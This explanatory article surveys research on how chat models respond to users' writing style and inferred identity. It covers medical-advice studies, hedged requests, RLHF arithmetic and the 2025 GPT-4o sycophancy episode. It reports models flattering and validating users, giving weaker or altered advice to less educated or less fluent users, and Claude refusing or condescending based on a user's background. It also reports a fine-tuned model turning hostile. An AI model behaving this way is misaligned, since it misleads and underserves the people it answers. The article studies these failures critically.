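Instruction tuning can even make a model more emotional. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes tests in which another AI spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke emotions such as frustration, for example by repeatedly misunderstanding the model or giving it impossible constraints. According to Hollowell's summary, pretrained Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models were about equally likely to express distress, but instruction tuning made Gemma more likely to do so. The quieter default that Anthropic found in Claude therefore results from Anthropic's training, and other developers' training may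 have a different effect.

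## When wording changes the substance of the answer

A chat model might treat a user's style as evidence about who is asking and change what it says, without copying the style. Suppose two people get a rash after starting a new medicine. One asks about it in careful sentences, and the other writes "rash all over since the new pills, what do i do". A model could answer both in the same calm, tidy prose but tell only the first to see a doctor if the rash spreads. Measuring how closely each answer matches the user's style wouldn't reveal that difference in advice.

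Pretraining encourages a model to infer who wrote a text, and a chat model could use the same inference to decide what the user needs. But if rewording a message changes the advice, that doesn't prove the model made such an inference. The new wording may have altered the facts in the message, made it harder to read, or changed an answer that was already uncertain.

### Do models guess who the user is?

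Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such guesses in three small chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They wrote conversations where a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. At several points they inserted an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and checked which group the model assigned the highest probability. They also trained classifiers to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity.

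When users hadn't described themselves, all three models drew conclusions about them from stereotypes, especially about their gender and race. Sometimes the stereotype overrode what the user had said. In one example, a user said he was a man and talked about designing clothes, and Gemma took him for a woman. The unfinished sentence invites the model to guess, so the classifiers, which could also return "no information", are better evidence. The cues were topics rather than wording, so the study doesn't show whether models draw similar conclusions from typos or hedges.

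A model can also identify who is asking without adapting its answer. In a small experiment from 2026, a system prompt described the user as a young child, but the user discussed pensions and family finances. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the user as an adult with adult concerns, but chose to keep explaining things in terms a child would understand because the developer had asked for that. In another conversation, where the system prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, it identified the mismatch and disregarded the description. These examples are only illustrative, because the experiment covers just seven conversations with this model, other language models played the users, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its reply.

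### Hedged requests get plainer drafts

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested much subtler cues. They took 427 writing requests from WildChat (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" in place of "I". The other removed these features and made the request more direct. They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

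Hedged requests generally got plainer replies, with shorter words and a lower reading level. The pattern was clearest for emails and job applications, and Mistral showed it least consistently. The table gives GPT-4's averages. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and similar words. The reading levels, in US school grades, come from a repeat of the experiment that also varied the name at the end of the document.

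| GPT-4's replies | Emails, hedged request | Emails, direct request | Job applications, hedged request | Job applications, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Reading level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Politeness markers | 1.14% | 1.07% | 0.44% | 0.32% |

These differences in formality and reading level are statistically significant but small. The abstract also says hedged requests got shorter replies. However, word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference wasn't significant in the repeat.

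The hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the direct ones, but the replies didn't differ significantly in politeness. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the politeness of a model's document depends on the type of document rather than on how the user asked for it.

Three people compared 60 rewritten requests with the originals and judged, by majority vote, that 57 kept the same task. But in some of the published examples, the hedged and direct versions ask for different things. One user wanted a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The direct version just asks for an improvement, while the hedged version adds that the letter should sound more engaging and bring out "her passion for the water and sailing", so a livelier, less formal letter is the right response to it. The hedged versions were also rated less realistic, averaging 3.35 out of 5, against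 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests.

Another problem is that a reply can contain more than the draft. In one published pair, the model answered the direct request with only an email, but added a few sentences of friendly conversation before the email when the request began "Let's compose an email together." Van Koevering and Field appear to have scored whole replies, so the conversation would lower that reply's formality score even if the two emails were equally formal.

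### Could the models just be copying?

Van Koevering and Field tested whether GPT-4 was only mirroring the requests. They used linear regression to predict a property of the reply, such as its formality, from the same property of the request. The request's formality accounted for 8.1% of the variation in the reply's formality (R²) in emails and 2.9% in job applications. The highest R² for any property was 34%, for the number of different words in job applications. They conclude that simple mirroring can't explain the results.

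A low R² is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because copying could explain the whole difference between two groups of replies and still account for little of the total variance. In emails, direct requests scored about 15 points higher on formality than hedged ones, and the replies to them scored about 3 points higher. A model that copied a fifth of any difference in the requests' formality would produce that whole 3-point gap. Suppose the replies also vary for other reasons, such as their subject, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A 3-point gap between two equal groups adds a variance of 1.5² = 2.25 to the 8² = 64 from those other reasons, so it accounts for only about 3% of the total.

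In their second test, a *mediation analysis*, the researchers checked whether the effect passes through particular words in the reply. For example, a hedged request might lower the reply's reading level by 0.4 grades and add half a hedge, while each extra hedge lowers the reading level by 0.2 grades. Then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 grades of the effect would pass through the added hedges, and the other 0.3 would need another explanation. The researchers analyzed hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and collective words together, and repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples to see how much the estimates varied.

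Some features of the requests carried over into GPT-4's emails, which averaged 1.5 hedges after hedged requests and 1.0 after direct ones. But these features explained only part of the effect, and only for a few of the measures, so GPT-4 was doing more than repeating the user's "maybe" and "lovely". It could still have been copying something the four counts don't measure, such as a generally conversational tone.

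### Did the models infer the user's gender?

If hedges affected the replies by suggesting that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have a similar effect. Van Koevering and Field therefore told the models to sign each document with a common man's or woman's name. The name made no significant difference to any measure, while the effects of hedging were about as large as before.

They also examined the internal activity of the small Llama model. One simple classifier could tell hedged requests from direct ones with 98.8% accuracy, and another could tell men's names from women's with 71.7%. Both did best at the fifth of the model's 28 layers, and the researchers suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender. But two kinds of information can share a layer without being related, and the paper describes these two as largely separate there. The first classifier could also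 reach most of its accuracy by counting hedges, without any information about the writer.

To find out which layers affect the output, the researchers replaced the activity for a hedged request with the activity for its direct version, one layer at a time. Replacing the activity in early layers changed the model's next-word predictions most. But this would probably have a large effect with almost any pair of different prompts, because all the later layers depend on the early ones. Steering the model towards the hedged requests made its replies more hesitant, and steering it harder made it repeat words meaninglessly. None of these results points specifically to gender. The null result for names is the most direct evidence about gender, and it suggests the models were responding to how the request was phrased.

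### Less fluent English

Users who write in a second language may get replies that are weaker in substance as well as less formal. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another language model scored the replies.

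The models didn't reproduce spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. When a request was one level higher on one aspect of fluency, rated on four levels, the reply scored on average 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for overall quality on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

One of the two aspects with the largest effects was "content" (relevance and development of ideas). A translator that follows an instruction to write thin content may leave out details that the user wanted. The scoring model was also given a good translation of the original request, so it could penalise a reply for missing something that the tested model never received. People rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some details may have been lost. The effect of "mechanics" (spelling,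 punctuation and formatting) was also among the largest, and it is harder to explain by lost details.

### Typos and exclamations in medical messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied medical advice, where mistakes could do real harm. They used 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases in which the patient's sex affected the medicine. A small language model rewrote the messages to sound emotional or uncertain, and a program added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalization. "I've developed a rash" became "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the emotional version and "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain one.

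GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test, referral or something similar. Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they asked again. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

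| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise that patients got less care. But for emotional language, only about half of the extra changes were towards managing at home, so the rest must have been away from it. That looks more like unstable advice than a consistent judgement about emotional patients. For uncertain language and typos, most of the extra changes were away from managing at home, and only lower-case text shifted the advice mainly towards it. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so answers that became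 right must have offset the new errors. The researchers describe the models as brittle and don't claim that a given rewrite reliably shifts the advice in one direction.

The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, including simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. Every change they tried, from typos to swapping the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 percentage points. The similarity of these drops is strange because the changes were so different. In the conversations, GPT-4 played the patient and answered in its own words, so most of the typos and stray spaces should have disappeared before the diagnosis. Some other difference in how the researchers handled the original and altered cases might explain part of the drop.

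Doctors might also reasonably change their advice when the wording changes, since "I think I've developed a rash" expresses some doubt about the symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when the gender or style changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with ten physicians and five models. Three physicians judged each message, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The study treated the majority view on the original message as the right answer.

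The best models handled the original messages well, with GPT-4o scoring 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Emotional language lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 1.3 for MedGemma.

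The physicians' accuracy hardly changed in these cases, partly because the cases were chosen from those in which they agreed with themselves. The models' drop in accuracy is more informative, because a change in wording that leaves doctors' advice the same probably shouldn't change a model's. Comparing doctors' advice is a better way to check that the task is unchanged than asking whether two messages mean the same thing, though a rewrite can alter the medical picture without changing a yes-or-no decision.

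In this study, most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and changing the wording often increased the excess. The earlier result mainly concerned too little care. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and scoring differ, but they make it hard to argue that models recognise a certain kind of patient and consistently recommend less care for that patient.

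### When the user says who they are

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each question and left the question unchanged. In these biographies, Jimmy from Texas "didn't get much schoolin'", Alexei comes from a small Russian village and speaks simple English, and Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Harvard. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science.

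These biographies differ in education, hobbies and dialect. To isolate education, the researchers also wrote pairs with very similar language and the same hobbies. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
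| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude scored far lower for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama scored much lower with any biography, and for American users it scored higher when the user was less educated, so much of its drop probably came from the extra text. Each score depends on one biography, so another description of a less educated Iranian might have given a different result.

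Claude lost some marks by refusing to answer. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", explicitly basing its refusal on an inference from the user's background.

Other replies look more like copying. When asked about investing, Claude wrote a stage direction about speaking broken English and then answered as a villager who knew little about money. It told another user that it had never heard of amniotic eggs because its schooling had been practical. In both replies, Claude seems to have treated the user's biography as a character to play, much as a pretrained model would. The low scores therefore mix two failures, underestimating the user and impersonating them.

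The study keeps the question constant but provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because the biographies state who the user is. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but a chatbot that remembers facts about its users could receive similar information.

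### Newer models and health questions

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while others were simpler and less organised. Formality varied separately, so a casual message could still sound medically informed.

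The models almost never refused, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. But users who sounded less informed got less complete answers with fewer concrete next steps. For questions in formal English, their answers scored 0.08 to 0.15 points worse on a five-point scale of missing substance than answers to users who sounded better informed, and all five models showed this gap. It was much smaller than the difference between the best and worst models, which was about 0.8 points.

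We would expect a consistent direction if models were judging how much the user could understand. But they could also have been answering slightly different questions. One of the original questions was how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, become active after menopause. Someone who doesn't know the word "osteoclast" might ask why bones get weaker, and a good answer to that needn't cover everything on a checklist written for the technical question.

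### When should different people get different answers?

A child who asks why the sky is blue should get simpler words than a physics student. Sometimes the substance should differ too. A safe dose of a painkiller can depend on a child's weight, and a pharmacist may want details about drug interactions that wouldn't help most patients. Requiring the same information for everyone would make some answers worse.

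When a user's wording suggests a trait, it makes sense to ask whether that trait affects the right answer and how strongly the wording indicates it. Age affects the right dose of a medicine, and "I'm eight" is good evidence of age. Missing capital letters reveal almost nothing about whether a rash is dangerous, so they shouldn't affect whether the model recommends seeing a doctor. If the answer depends on a trait that the wording doesn't reliably indicate, the model can ask the user.

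Mistakes in style are also easier to correct than mistakes in substance. Someone who finds an explanation too technical can ask for a simpler one, but someone who is never told that a symptom needs urgent attention doesn't know to ask. Leaving out the warning because a user writes informally is therefore a much worse error than using an unnecessarily simple word.

The style of a cover letter is part of what the user needs, and the reader who matters is the employer. An applicant who writes "maybe we could sort of polish this?" probably doesn't want a hesitant letter. Van Koevering and Field recommend training models to write for the document's audience, which would still let users ask for a friendlier tone.

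Xu and colleagues count missing medical content as a fault, but not plain wording. They tried a prompt that told models to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adapting the language to the user. It reduced the score for missing substance in most of the models, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus. But the gap between well-informed and less-informed users may not have narrowed, because the prompt may have improved the answers to both groups equally.

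## How training decides which features of a message matter

Instruction tuning weakens some kinds of style matching much more than others. OLMo 2 almost stopped matching casual English but kept matching formal English. In the sixteen-model comparison, tuned models copied less of the other speaker's phrasing but repeated more names. The mathematics of RLHF may explain this, since it suggests that training should change the features of a reply that raters care about and leave the others roughly as they were.

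### The reward and the penalty

RLHF raises the reward model's scores while a penalty keeps the chat model near its starting point, so the quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how much the reply probabilities have changed since training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p_new(reply) × ln(p_new(reply) / p_old(reply))

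It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model puts more probability on replies that used to be unlikely. The best possible probabilities have a simple form:

p_new(reply) = p_old(reply) × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two replies, so training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). We used this result in the earlier calculation about long replies.

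Suppose a user insults a model that can reply with either a retort or a calm answer. Before this training, it retorts 60% of the time. The calm answer scores two points higher, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of the calm answer by e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 to 4.93. The retort's share falls to 1/(1 + 4.93), or about 17%.

The next table compares this solution with leaving the model unchanged and with removing the retort completely. The retort earns a reward of 0, and the calm answer earns a reward of 2.

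| Model | Retort | Calm answer | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best trade-off | 17% | 83% | 1.66 | 0.39 | 1.27 |
| Never retorts | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

Some retorts survive because removing the last of them would add more to the divergence penalty than to the reward. A weaker penalty removes more of them, and with β = 0.5 the retort's share falls to under 3%.

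*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this is the same arithmetic as updating a belief on evidence. The old probabilities are the starting belief, and e^(reward/β) is the weight of the evidence. A pretrained model's guess about who wrote the prompt therefore still affects the trained model's replies, but a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

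### When raters don't care about a feature

Suppose the model answers a casual message casually 60% of the time and formally 40%, and raters like both equally. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the 60/40 split remains. If this is right, a chat model could learn never to return an insult and still copy its user's slang.

Raters may not be indifferent to slang, though. A general preference for formal replies would make matching look much weaker, even if nobody objected to matching itself. Suppose the starting model replies casually to 60% of casual messages and 10% of formal ones, and raters always score formal replies two points higher:

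| User's message | Casual replies before training | Casual replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 60% | 17% |
| Formal | 10% | 1.5% |

Training shrinks the gap between how often the model replies casually to casual and to formal messages from 50 percentage points to about 15. But the odds of a casual reply are still 13.5 times higher after a casual message than after a formal one. By this measure, the model responds to the user's style as strongly as it did before training, but its default style leaves much less room for the rate of casual replies to change.

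The same calculation can explain why tone has so little effect on accuracy. In the invented example about careless sources, the expected error rate was 17.5% after a sloppy prompt and 7.6% after a tidy one. If correct answers receive three more points of reward than wrong ones, again with β = 1, the error rates fall to about 1.0% and 0.4%, and the gap between them shrinks from about ten percentage points to less than one. This assumes that the model can tell which answer is right, since rewarding correct answers can't help it choose one it can't recognise.

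### Features that come together

Raters score whole replies, and the features of a reply are rarely independent. If retorts tend to be casual, a preference for calm replies will also make the model more formal. In the example below, raters don't care about formality at all, but they score both kinds of calm answer two points higher than both kinds of retort:

| Reply | Before training | After training |
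|---|---|---|
| Casual retort | 45% | 13% |
| Formal retort | 15% | 4% |
| Casual calm answer | 15% | 31% |
| Formal calm answer | 25% | 52% |

The share of casual replies falls from 60% to 44%. Formality rises only because more of the calm answers were formal to begin with.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found many links of this kind between styles. They gave eight models a system prompt asking for one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "professional", and compared the replies with ones written without a style instruction, asking for similar lengths in both cases. Another language model then judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given style.

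In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made replies seem less professional in six of the eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional in 37.6% of 500 comparisons, when no effect would give about 50%. Across all pairs of different styles, asking for one style moved the judge's result for the other an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so these percentages measure how consistent the shifts were, not how large.

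These side effects came from instructions. The researchers also tried to undo some of them by training models on example replies and preference data, as developers do in instruction tuning. This often restored the suppressed style but commonly weakened the one they had asked for. A developer who wants a model to be warmer without becoming less professional may therefore have to reward both warmth and professionalism.

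### How well the account fits

The cleanest test comes from OLMo 2 7B's final stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Such checks should not favor British or American spelling, so we would expect this stage to leave the model's matching of British spelling unchanged, and it stayed almost exactly the same.

The earlier stages are harder to interpret. Preference training roughly halved the spelling score. Raters may have preferred American spelling itself or something else that usually came with it. The score had already fallen during training on example replies, before any reward was involved. If nearly all of those replies used American spelling regardless of the user's spelling, the model could have learned directly from them to use American spelling by default.

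InstructGPT's toxic continuations of sentence openings show a limit of this account. The formula treats every message separately and assumes the model has a reward for each one, but in practice the reward model has to predict what people would like in cases they never rated, such as bare sentence openings.

A real model also uses the same parameters for every message, so training on one kind can change its replies to another. Anthropic found that tuning changed Claude's internal emotional activity in much the same way for neutral and emotionally difficult messages. A preference that raters expressed about replies to ordinary questions could also have affected replies to angry ones.

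As the account predicts, training changes some features more than others. This is limited evidence for the account, because researchers rarely measure what the raters preferred. If we infer the preferences from the trained model, we can explain any result by assuming that raters cared about whatever changed. A proper test would first ask raters to choose between replies that differ only in one feature, such as formality. Researchers would then use those choices to predict how much training should change that feature, and compare the prediction with the actual change.

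### What does tuning add to a pretrained model?

The formula changes the probability of a reply only if the starting model gives that reply a probability above zero. RLHF therefore seems to select from what a model has already learned, though researchers disagree about how well that describes instruction tuning.

One view is that tuning mostly selects a style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users.

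*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their pretrained versions token by token. At about 78% of positions in a tuned Llama 2 model's replies, its token was also the pretrained version's top choice. Many of the exceptions were stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers. The researchers also got pretrained models to behave much like tuned ones by giving them a system prompt and three example conversations.

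The 78% agreement doesn't show that the two models would write similar replies on their own, because at each position the pretrained model was given everything the tuned model had written so far. Once a reply to an insult begins "I'm sorry this has been frustrating", even a pretrained model will probably continue politely. The two models could agree on nearly every later token and still give opposite replies if each wrote its own opening.

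Later work also found limits to the idea. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that a few examples were enough to give a model the right style for mathematics problems, but its accuracy kept improving with more examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that prompting pretrained models with examples gave worse results than tuning them.

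In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose instead that tuning selects a character. A character has aims, habits and a temper as well as a style, and training that changes one of these should tend to change the others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this. After the researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it began giving hostile and harmful answers to unrelated questions. A shift to a more malicious character could explain those answers in a way that a change of style wouldn't.

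A third possibility is that tuning teaches behaviour that the pretrained model didn't have. The formula excludes this only for replies with a probability of exactly zero. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.4 points raises a reply from one in a million to about even odds. Mathematically, this is selection, but nobody would have seen such a reply from the pretrained model.

The three accounts make different predictions about rude messages:

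| What training mainly does | Reply to an insult unlike any in training | What else changes if developers train for calm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Selects a style | Civil, because the same style applies to every message | Wording, but not ability or judgement |
| Selects a character | What a patient assistant would write, unless the conversation suggests another character | Related traits, such as how the model takes praise |
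| Teaches new behaviour | Hard to predict, and possibly a retort | Little beyond messages like those in training |

For tone, the character account seems to fit best. A description of a polite assistant made Gopher more polite without any tuning, so pretrained models already have some of the behaviour. Strong emotion made Gemma 3 4B drop its assistant manner, which is easier to explain if the conversation had brought out a different character than if the model had learned one style for all messages.

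InstructGPT's toxic continuations fit both the view that tuning teaches particular behaviours and the view that it selects a character. They look like a failure to generalise, but a bare sentence opening contains no assistant, so selecting a polite character wouldn't necessarily make the continuation polite. The results with mathematics problems suggest that, for reasoning and accuracy, more training examples do more than select a style. A model could easily have both a selected character and newly learned ways of solving problems.

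An experiment on rude messages could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train a pretrained model only on civil conversations and then insult it. If it stayed calm, it would not have needed examples of calm replies to insults. They could then train a second copy on the same answers, rewritten to be just as civil but slightly impatient with the user's mistakes. If only the second copy became hostile when insulted, the model's character would matter as well as its style.

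### GPT-4o and the user's "vibe"

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025. The release notes described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but users found that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

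The system prompt was an obvious possible cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after the change. The old version included the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new version had instructions to be warm and honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also initially said that the old system prompt had unintended effects.

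But Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the phrase about the user's vibe as the cause, and that other people said it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction that stayed the same can't by itself explain why the model suddenly changed. OpenAI used the new prompt to reduce the problem temporarily while it restored the old model.

The instruction could still have made things worse. A more sycophantic model might respond to "match the user's vibe" by agreeing with the user, when the previous version had only matched the tone. To find out, OpenAI could test both versions with and without the instruction. If removing it made the new version much less sycophantic but hardly affected the old one, then much of the new version's sycophancy came from the combination of the instruction and the training.

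OpenAI mainly blamed the training, which combines reward signals for several things, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

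In an invented example, an honest reply scores two points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but three points lower on users' thumbs ratings, and the model starts by giving each reply half the time. With β = 1, training on the main signal alone leads the model to give the honest reply 88% of the time. If the main signal counts for 60% of the reward and thumbs ratings for 40%, the honest reply's advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the model gives it only 50% of the time, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

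OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no separate figures for the changes it had combined, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. The people who tried the update liked it, and its automatic test results were good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but didn't yet use that research when deciding whether to release a model.

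OpenAI kept trying to match users after this. In January 2026, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. Less than three weeks later, it updated the model to sound "more measured and grounded". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month.

### What developers want their models to match

OpenAI wants users to be able to change a model's tone but not the facts it states. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) therefore gives the rule against sycophancy a higher level of authority than the guideline on professional tone, so a chatty or angry message shouldn't weaken the rule. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

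In OpenAI's examples, if a user excitedly announces that they are going to be a lawyer, the model should celebrate with them, and asking whether they feel ready for the work counts as a mistake. When a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, the model should sympathise. However, it violates the guidance if it replies "parents can be such drama sometimes lol" and suggests sneaking out of the window. That reply matches the teenager's style, but it also takes the teenager's side and gives bad advice.

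OpenAI's rules are much stricter about copying in voice conversations than in text, where a user's "yooooooooo" can count as permission to write casually. In voice, the model should not change its accent or the way it speaks during a conversation unless the user explicitly asks. For example, answering a question about Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent is a violation. Both examples come from the October 2025 version of the rules.

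Anthropic's January 2026 constitution compares Claude to a good actor and lets it take on another voice if someone has a legitimate reason to ask. It also discourages flattery and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

The constitution allows Claude to set boundaries when users insult it or keep abusing it. A reply such as "The answer is 408, but please stop insulting me" responds to the rudeness without copying it. A test that scores replies only from rude to polite could easily miss this or count it as retaliation.

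These documents describe what the companies want, and raters or automatic graders have to turn them into rewards. A grader told to reward an appropriate tone has to decide whether a joking reply to a joking complaint is friendly or dismissive. Two developers with the same rule could still train different behaviour because their graders decide differently.

### Does a longer conversation make a model more agreeable?

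Weeks of conversation reveal much more about a user than a single message does. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students in the United States use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 messages per student. They then tested how this history affected other replies.

The researchers compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without the history. Another language model judged whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user, and the researchers treated failures to do so as a sign of sycophancy. They also replaced the full history with a memory profile (a short summary of what the model had learned about the user) and with artificial conversations.

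Memory profiles increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the students' conversations increased it by 25%, while the profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, but one model is too little evidence that newer models no longer have the problem.

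The results don't suggest that copying the user's style was the main cause of the increase in sycophancy. A memory profile had the largest effect on three of the models, though it keeps facts about the user and hardly any of their wording. Even the artificial conversations increased sycophancy by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini. Any earlier conversation may make a model treat the exchange as friendlier, or the models may have continued the manner of the earlier replies.

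Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Explanations moved about a quarter to half a point towards a student's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model could correctly infer those views. Of the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred 45% of the students' views at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini inferred 71%.

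Whether this second effect is a fault depends on what changed. An explanation of a tax law can start with the part that matters most to a libertarian without getting anything wrong. But it is misleading if it leaves out the main objection to the libertarian's view. The students rated how far the explanation reflected their perspective, so we can't tell from their ratings which kind of change occurred.

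### Matching users while keeping a stable style

A chatbot that matches the style of every message will change its style as often as its user does. Someone who writes a formal question, then a joke, then another formal question might get replies that seem to come from different speakers. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) measured how much matching a developer has to give up to prevent this.

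Brandt described the style of each message with eight numbers, including formality, sentiment, sentence length and the share of function words. After each user message, the software set a target style for the reply and turned it into instructions in the system prompt. Brandt compared several ways of setting the target: copying the user's style fully, limiting how much the style could change with each reply, ignoring small changes, and averaging the user's latest style with the chatbot's previous style.

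A simplified example scores style with one number, from 0 (very formal) to 10 (very casual). The user's four messages score 2, 8, 2 and 8, and the chatbot starts at its usual style, 5. With averaging, each reply falls halfway between the user's latest message and the chatbot's previous style, so the replies score about 3.5, 5.8, 3.9 and 5.9.

| Policy | Average distance from the user | Average change between replies |
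|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | 0 | 6.0 |
| Average with the previous reply | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Always use the default style | 3.0 | 0 |

Averaging removes about two thirds of the change between replies and still keeps the chatbot closer to the user than its default style would.

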